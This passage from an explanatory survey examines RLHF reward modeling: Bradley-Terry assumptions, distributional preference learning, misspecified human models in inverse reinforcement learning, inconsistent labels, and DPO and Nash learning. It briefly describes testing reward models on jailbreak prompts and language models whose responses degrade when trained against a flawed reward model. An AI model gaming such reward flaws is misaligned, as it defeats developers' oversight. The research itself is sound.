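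This proof assumes that people never make errors, but the impossibility remains when they do, even though the error rate revealed the size of the reward gap in the earlier example of the risky bet. Shirali and colleagues proved that the impossibility holds for any choice model whose probabilities vary continuously with reward, provided the data doesn't record who gave which answer. For example, suppose 60 percent of people favor A by 3 points, 40 percent favor B by 6, and all of them follow the Bradley-Terry formula. They will pick A 57 percent of the time, just as they would if everyone favored A by 0.3, even though B is better on average in the divided population.

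### Learning a range of rewards

Since comparisons can't reveal the average, Siththaranjan and his coauthors propose distributional preference learning, which at least shows where labelers disagree. It gives each response a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. One version learns the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and the other assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced rewards. For each labeled pair, the model computes the probability that a random draw from the chosen response's distribution is higher than one from the rejected response's. As in ordinary reward modeling, the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

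The researchers tested this on a data set from Anthropic in which labelers judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The type of prompt usually revealed which criterion the labelers had used, so the researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then trained reward models and gave them pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

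| Method | Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten rewards | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten rewards, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

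The new method did worse than the standard one until the researchers added risk aversion, which means scoring each response by a reward near the bottom of its range, with 99 percent of the range above it. A harmful response to a jailbreak prompt is often helpful in the narrow sense, so helpfulness and harmlessness conflict and the response has a wide range of rewards. Scoring it near the bottom of that range puts it below a safe refusal more often.

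The experiment shows that the method can detect a conflict between two criteria without data on which one each labeler used. But the team tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them. Risk aversion also suits this test unusually well, because the divisive responses were the ones developers wanted to avoid. With the college chatbot, risk aversion could further lower the score of information about Pell Grants.

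Zhang and colleagues tested the 2023 mean-and-spread method on their two data sets of real disagreements. They gave each method a pair that divided labelers and a pair they agreed on, and measured how often it identified the divisive one. Guessing would succeed half the time. Standard Bradley-Terry models succeeded 44 to 49 percent of the time, and the 2023 method succeeded 55 percent of the time on one data set and 57 percent on the other. However, the 2023 method predicted individual labelers' choices with only 53 and 57 percent accuracy, compared with 65 to 68 percent for the standard models. Zhang's team then improved it by also using ties and the strength of each preference. The new version matched the standard models' accuracy and identified the divisive pair 62 and 58 percent of the time, which is still not very reliable.

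*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons don't determine the means and spreads uniquely. For example, doubling all of them leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Doubling also preserves the ranking of responses, even under risk aversion, so it can't by itself explain the method's weak results. But the learned means and spreads were strongly correlated, which suggests that training had not separated quality from disagreement.

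The team solved this by adding two rough labels for each response, showing whether it clears a low and a high bar for quality. They proved that these labels determine both the mean and the spread. After training on one of Zhang's data sets, their models scored 78 to 82 percent on a standard test of reward models, compared with 73 percent for the plain mean-and-spread model and 72 percent for Bradley-Terry. When they trained language models against the reward models, responses soon got worse with the plain mean-and-spread model but stayed good with the new one.

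These results are encouraging, but the quality labels came from other AI models, so some of the gain may come from the extra information in those labels. Another reward model, rather than people, judged the trained language models' responses. A single mean and spread also can't describe ratings from two opposed groups of labelers. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that repeated human ratings often form such clusters, and proposes a reward model that can represent them.

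### Why RLHF works anyway

Although Bradley-Terry training can rank the majority's favorite below another response, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that it works in practice because developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. Each response then wins or loses each comparison outright, and its Borda score depends only on how many it wins, so a response that beats all the others must come first. The researchers call this benefit "largely incidental" because it comes from saving money.

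The theorem is correct, but when each comparison has only one label, the "majority" is a single person. Suppose that in the example with A, B and C, a different randomly chosen labeler judges each pair. A beats both of the others only 36 percent of the time, and B does so 40 percent of the time. In the remaining 24 percent, the answers form a cycle and all three responses get the same reward. The reward model is fitted to these answers, which often don't reflect what most people prefer. A real reward model also learns from similar comparisons across many prompts, so it probably still averages over people who disagree.

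When each comparison has several labels, Xiao's team suggests taking a majority vote on each pair before training. The reward model then ranks responses by how many of these votes they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. In the example, A wins two votes, B one and C none, so A comes first. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already train on majority votes. But after a majority vote, a 51 to 49 split looks the same as a unanimous choice, and a minority with a lot at stake, like the low-income students, has even less influence.

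A different approach is to keep track of which answers came from the same person. Suppose half the labelers rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it also would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B, so separate comparisons can't distinguish the two populations. Full rankings can, because the middle response is always B in the first population and always A in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result that identifying hidden types of labelers requires rankings of three or more responses. Halpern's survey describes work showing that two comparisons per person can be enough under mild conditions. InstructGPT's rankings contained this kind of information, but the loss didn't use this information after the team split the rankings into pairs.

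## Does a wrong choice model make the reward model unreliable?

People may judge clips by regret, and labelers may want different things, but developers still usually fit one reward function to everyone's answers. Casper and colleagues call this a "doubly-misspecified" problem. First, a single person's preferences depend on context and change over time in ways that a score for each response can't easily capture. Second, a single reward function can't represent everyone in a group. In three large RLHF projects, labelers agreed with each other or with the researchers only 63 to 77 percent of the time.

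*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives an example of the first mismatch. In an experiment, changing what people believed about the agent's abilities changed their preferences. A reward model whose only input is the agent's behavior can't account for those beliefs.

Casper and colleagues call both mismatches "fundamental", meaning that overcoming them would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They call a problem "tractable" if developers could deal with it by doing RLHF better. They admit that the distinction is soft. Labelers' careless mistakes count as tractable although nobody can eliminate them, and the difficulty of capturing one person's values counts as fundamental although better modeling would reduce it. They consider the second mismatch a limit of AI alignment in general, not of RLHF in particular.

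The word "fundamental" therefore doesn't indicate how much damage a mismatch does. A reward model could have both flaws and still rank most responses correctly. The damage depends on how errors in the choice model affect the reward.

### How errors carry over to the reward

Casper and colleagues cite *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) as evidence that wrong assumptions about people can spoil the learned reward. The paper is more reassuring than the citation suggests. Hong and colleagues study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of a task instead of from comparisons, and examine whether a small error in the model of the demonstrator leads to a small or a large error in the reward.

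Hong and colleagues first proved that when actions can vary continuously, one can construct, for any data set, a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward is very far from the inferred one. In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and the data contain a single pick. A person whose reward has a certain extreme form is about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around the observed one. The interval is so narrow that this hardly changes their overall behavior, but it makes the observed pick strong evidence for the extreme reward. Real people are unlikely to have biases that fit the data set so closely.

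Under further conditions, the researchers proved a reassuring result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between real and assumed behavior

The gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Halving this gap halves the largest error the reward can have. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that people respond to rewards in a consistent direction. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

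They also tested the idea with 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play toward how people actually played, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the reward. However, the only unknown in the reward was the position of the landing pad, whereas a reward for text can be wrong in far more ways.

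*Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming a person is Boltzmann-rational hurt reward inference far more than the person's irrationality itself. If someone looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward, the Boltzmann model implies that a distant reward can't be much better, even though the person never considered it. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' result, because a very short-sighted person behaves very differently from a Boltzmann-rational one.

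Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates when data are unlimited. If the learned reward only needs to have the right optimal behavior, the model works as long as the person, in every situation, chooses the best actions most often and each of the others sometimes. If the reward must also correctly rank all other ways of behaving, the model tolerates only a wrong value of β, the person's overall rationality. This stricter standard matters because trained systems seldom behave optimally, so the reward has to distinguish better imperfect behavior from worse.

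Neither guarantee holds if developers are wrong about the person's discount factor or about how actions affect the world. Suppose a person who discounts rewards by 2 percent per step chooses 100 points now over 101.5 points one step later. Developers who assume a 1 percent discount will infer that the later prize is worth less than about 101 points. An agent trained with that discount will then take the 100 points, even though the true reward makes waiting better.

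*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a tiny error in the discount factor can produce a very wrong reward. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that such an error would lead to only slightly wrong behavior. In the 2024 paper, they measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all behavior identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance can be about 0.5, which means the two rewards have almost nothing in common. They also proved that if behavior varies continuously with reward, as in the Boltzmann model, a tiny change in behavior can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

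Near-ties explain part of this second result. If a bias lowers someone's chance of picking A over B from 50.5 to 49.5 percent, it reverses the inferred preference, and if there are no other options the distance is 1. But the person hardly cares which one they get, so little is lost. The proofs also cover every possible reward function, and Skalse and Abate note that ruling some out might avoid the worst cases. They also criticize the reassuring result for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, which is seldom true in practice.

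The results about discounting and the effects of actions apply to clips, long conversations and agents that take many steps, but not to single responses.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the prediction for a single pair can also change sharply when the predictions for other pairs shift slightly, a problem Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) examine in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*. Suppose people prefer A to C 99 percent of the time and B to C 98 percent of the time. The formula then implies that 67 percent prefer A to B. If training puts the first figure at 99.99 percent instead, the prediction for A over B rises to 99.5 percent. If training puts it at 98.01 percent, the prediction falls to 50 percent, and below 98 percent the order reverses. Comparing two good responses only through a third, terrible one is therefore unreliable.

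### When only the order matters

The main defense of Bradley-Terry reward models is that their predicted probabilities can be wrong as long as they rank responses correctly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) make this argument in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, where they call correct ranking "order consistency". Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the reward model scores them 1, 10 and 11. Its predicted probabilities are badly wrong, but a system that writes all three responses and returns the highest-scoring one still picks the best.

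Sun and colleagues proved that a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the true differences in reward if the Bradley-Terry assumptions hold and there are enough labels. The proof also requires that similar responses have similar rewards and that few pairs have extreme gaps. In the training data, each response usually appears in only one comparison, whereas each chatbot in a public ranking of 130 took part in more than 26,000 on average. A reward model can manage with so few because it generalizes from similar responses.

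However, the Bradley-Terry loss isn't necessary. The researchers instead ignore which responses were paired. They label every chosen response a win and every rejected one a loss, train an ordinary classifier to predict wins from a single response, and use the predicted log odds of winning as the reward. This estimates how often a response beats a random opponent, which is close to estimating the Borda count directly, so switching to the classifier doesn't avoid that voting rule.

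The team compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models, two data sets, and labels of varying number and quality. In each test, a separate "golden" reward model scored the response that the tested model had ranked highest out of 500. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as the labels got worse. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong. If the disagreements in the three RLHF projects were all random errors and every pair was equally hard, about 13 to 25 percent of their labels would be wrong. Real data therefore probably resemble the conditions that favored the classifiers.

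The golden reward model also supplied the labels, with errors that followed the Bradley-Terry formula. So the classifiers did better overall even though the Bradley-Terry assumption was true, which is good evidence that having the right choice model isn't decisive. But because the labels followed the formula, the experiments can't show what happens when people depart from it.

The team's formal guarantee for order consistency is also too demanding to help much in practice. For example, guaranteeing that 75 percent of pairs are in the right order would require a reward model that matches 99.75 percent of the labels and labelers who are about 97 percent accurate on practically every pair. InstructGPT's reward models matched about 72 percent of labels. Reward models may order pairs much better than the proof guarantees, but the proof doesn't show that they do.

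Ranking responses in the right order is not always enough for reinforcement learning. Developers usually penalize a language model for moving away from its starting point, so the size of a reward gap determines how far the language model moves. If the reward model turns a true gap of 1 into a gap of 9, the language model will favor the better response much more strongly than it should.

The defense also assumes that each response has a true reward and that labelers identify the better response more often than not. Random errors then average out. But order consistency only means that the reward model ranks responses the way most labelers do. If most labelers overlook the same mistake in a response, more data will only make the reward model more consistently fail to penalize it.

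### Do the labels reflect stable preferences?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether a label always reflects a preference. They cite sixty years of behavioral research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion and that rewording a question can change their answers.

They searched two data sets for people who had rated nearly the same thing more than once on a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot responses, 20 percent of the pairs of ratings by the same person differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 29 percent of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points when two prompts meant the same thing but used different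 words, and 17 percent differed by more than 30. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another. The PluriHarms figures come from only three pairs of equivalent prompts.

The researchers classified 44 cases in PRISM in which a person had rated identical responses very differently. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed an opinion on the spot in 14. Because they had selected the cases for inconsistency, this doesn't mean that most labels reflect no real preference.

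In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. Random errors that cancel out would not have this effect. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores could come from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The inconsistent raters may also be more permissive, in which case removing them removes their views as well as their errors.

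Scores may also be less stable than comparisons, as Christiano's team found in 2017. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially those between a clearly good and a clearly bad response, probably reflect stable preferences. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

Random guessing by labelers harms a Bradley-Terry reward model less than a bias that most of them share. If a fifth of labelers guess, a 73 percent preference for A falls to 68 percent, but A still ranks first. If the wording or order of the responses pushes most labelers in the same direction, the ranking can reverse, and the reward model can't distinguish this bias from a real preference.

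### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. It starts from the usual goal of earning a high reward while staying close to the original language model. Write π₀(A) for the original model's probability of writing response A, π(A) for the trained model's, and λ for the strength of the penalty for moving away. The best possible model then satisfies

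π(A) = π₀(A) × exp(r(A)/λ) / constant

The constant is the same for every response to a given prompt. Solving for the reward gives λ × log(π(A)/π₀(A)) plus another constant, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A over B) = σ(λ × log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − λ × log(π(B)/π₀(B)))

Developers can fit the language model directly to the labels, using the same loss that trains a reward model. Suppose the original model writes A and B equally often, 73 percent of labelers prefer A, and the KL penalty weight λ is 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is about 1, so the trained model should write A about 7.4 times as often as B. Objections to the Bradley-Terry model of labelers therefore apply to this method too.

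Unanimous labels, which push an ordinary reward model's scores ever further apart, here push the probability of the rejected response toward zero, whatever the value of λ. The penalty then no longer keeps the model close to its starting point. Sun and colleagues cite this kind of overfitting as a known weakness of the method.

In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback. It uses a network that takes two responses together and predicts how often people prefer the first, rather than giving each response its own reward. Training then aims for a language model whose responses people would prefer at least half the time over those of any other model, which is called a Nash equilibrium in game theory.

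This approach allows preferences to form cycles. Suppose a third of labelers rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. A Bradley-Terry model trained equally on all three pairs gives every response the same reward and predicts 50 percent for every pair. A network that takes both responses as input can learn the correct 67 percent, and the equilibrium policy produces each response a third of the time.

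The two methods can also disagree when there is no cycle. In the earlier example, Bradley-Terry training ranked B first although A beat both rivals by 60 to 40. Nash learning would select A, and adding a paraphrase of C would not change that. But Nash learning does not account for how strongly people feel, and it relies on the same labels.

### What current training still takes from human comparisons

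Some newer training methods don't use human comparisons. If a program can check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code, developers can reward correct results without assuming anything about how people choose. A grader can also score a response directly against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. AI judges often replace human labelers, but if the judge compares pairs and developers fit a reward model to its answers in the usual way, they are making the Bradley-Terry assumption about the judge instead.

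Bradley-Terry is still a standard baseline in research on reward models, including the 2026 work by Fang's team. Ghafouri and colleagues say human preference data may become less important as developers turn to automatic checks and AI-generated supervision. But they describe such data as still central to safety training, personalization and evaluation, where there is often no correct answer for a program to check.
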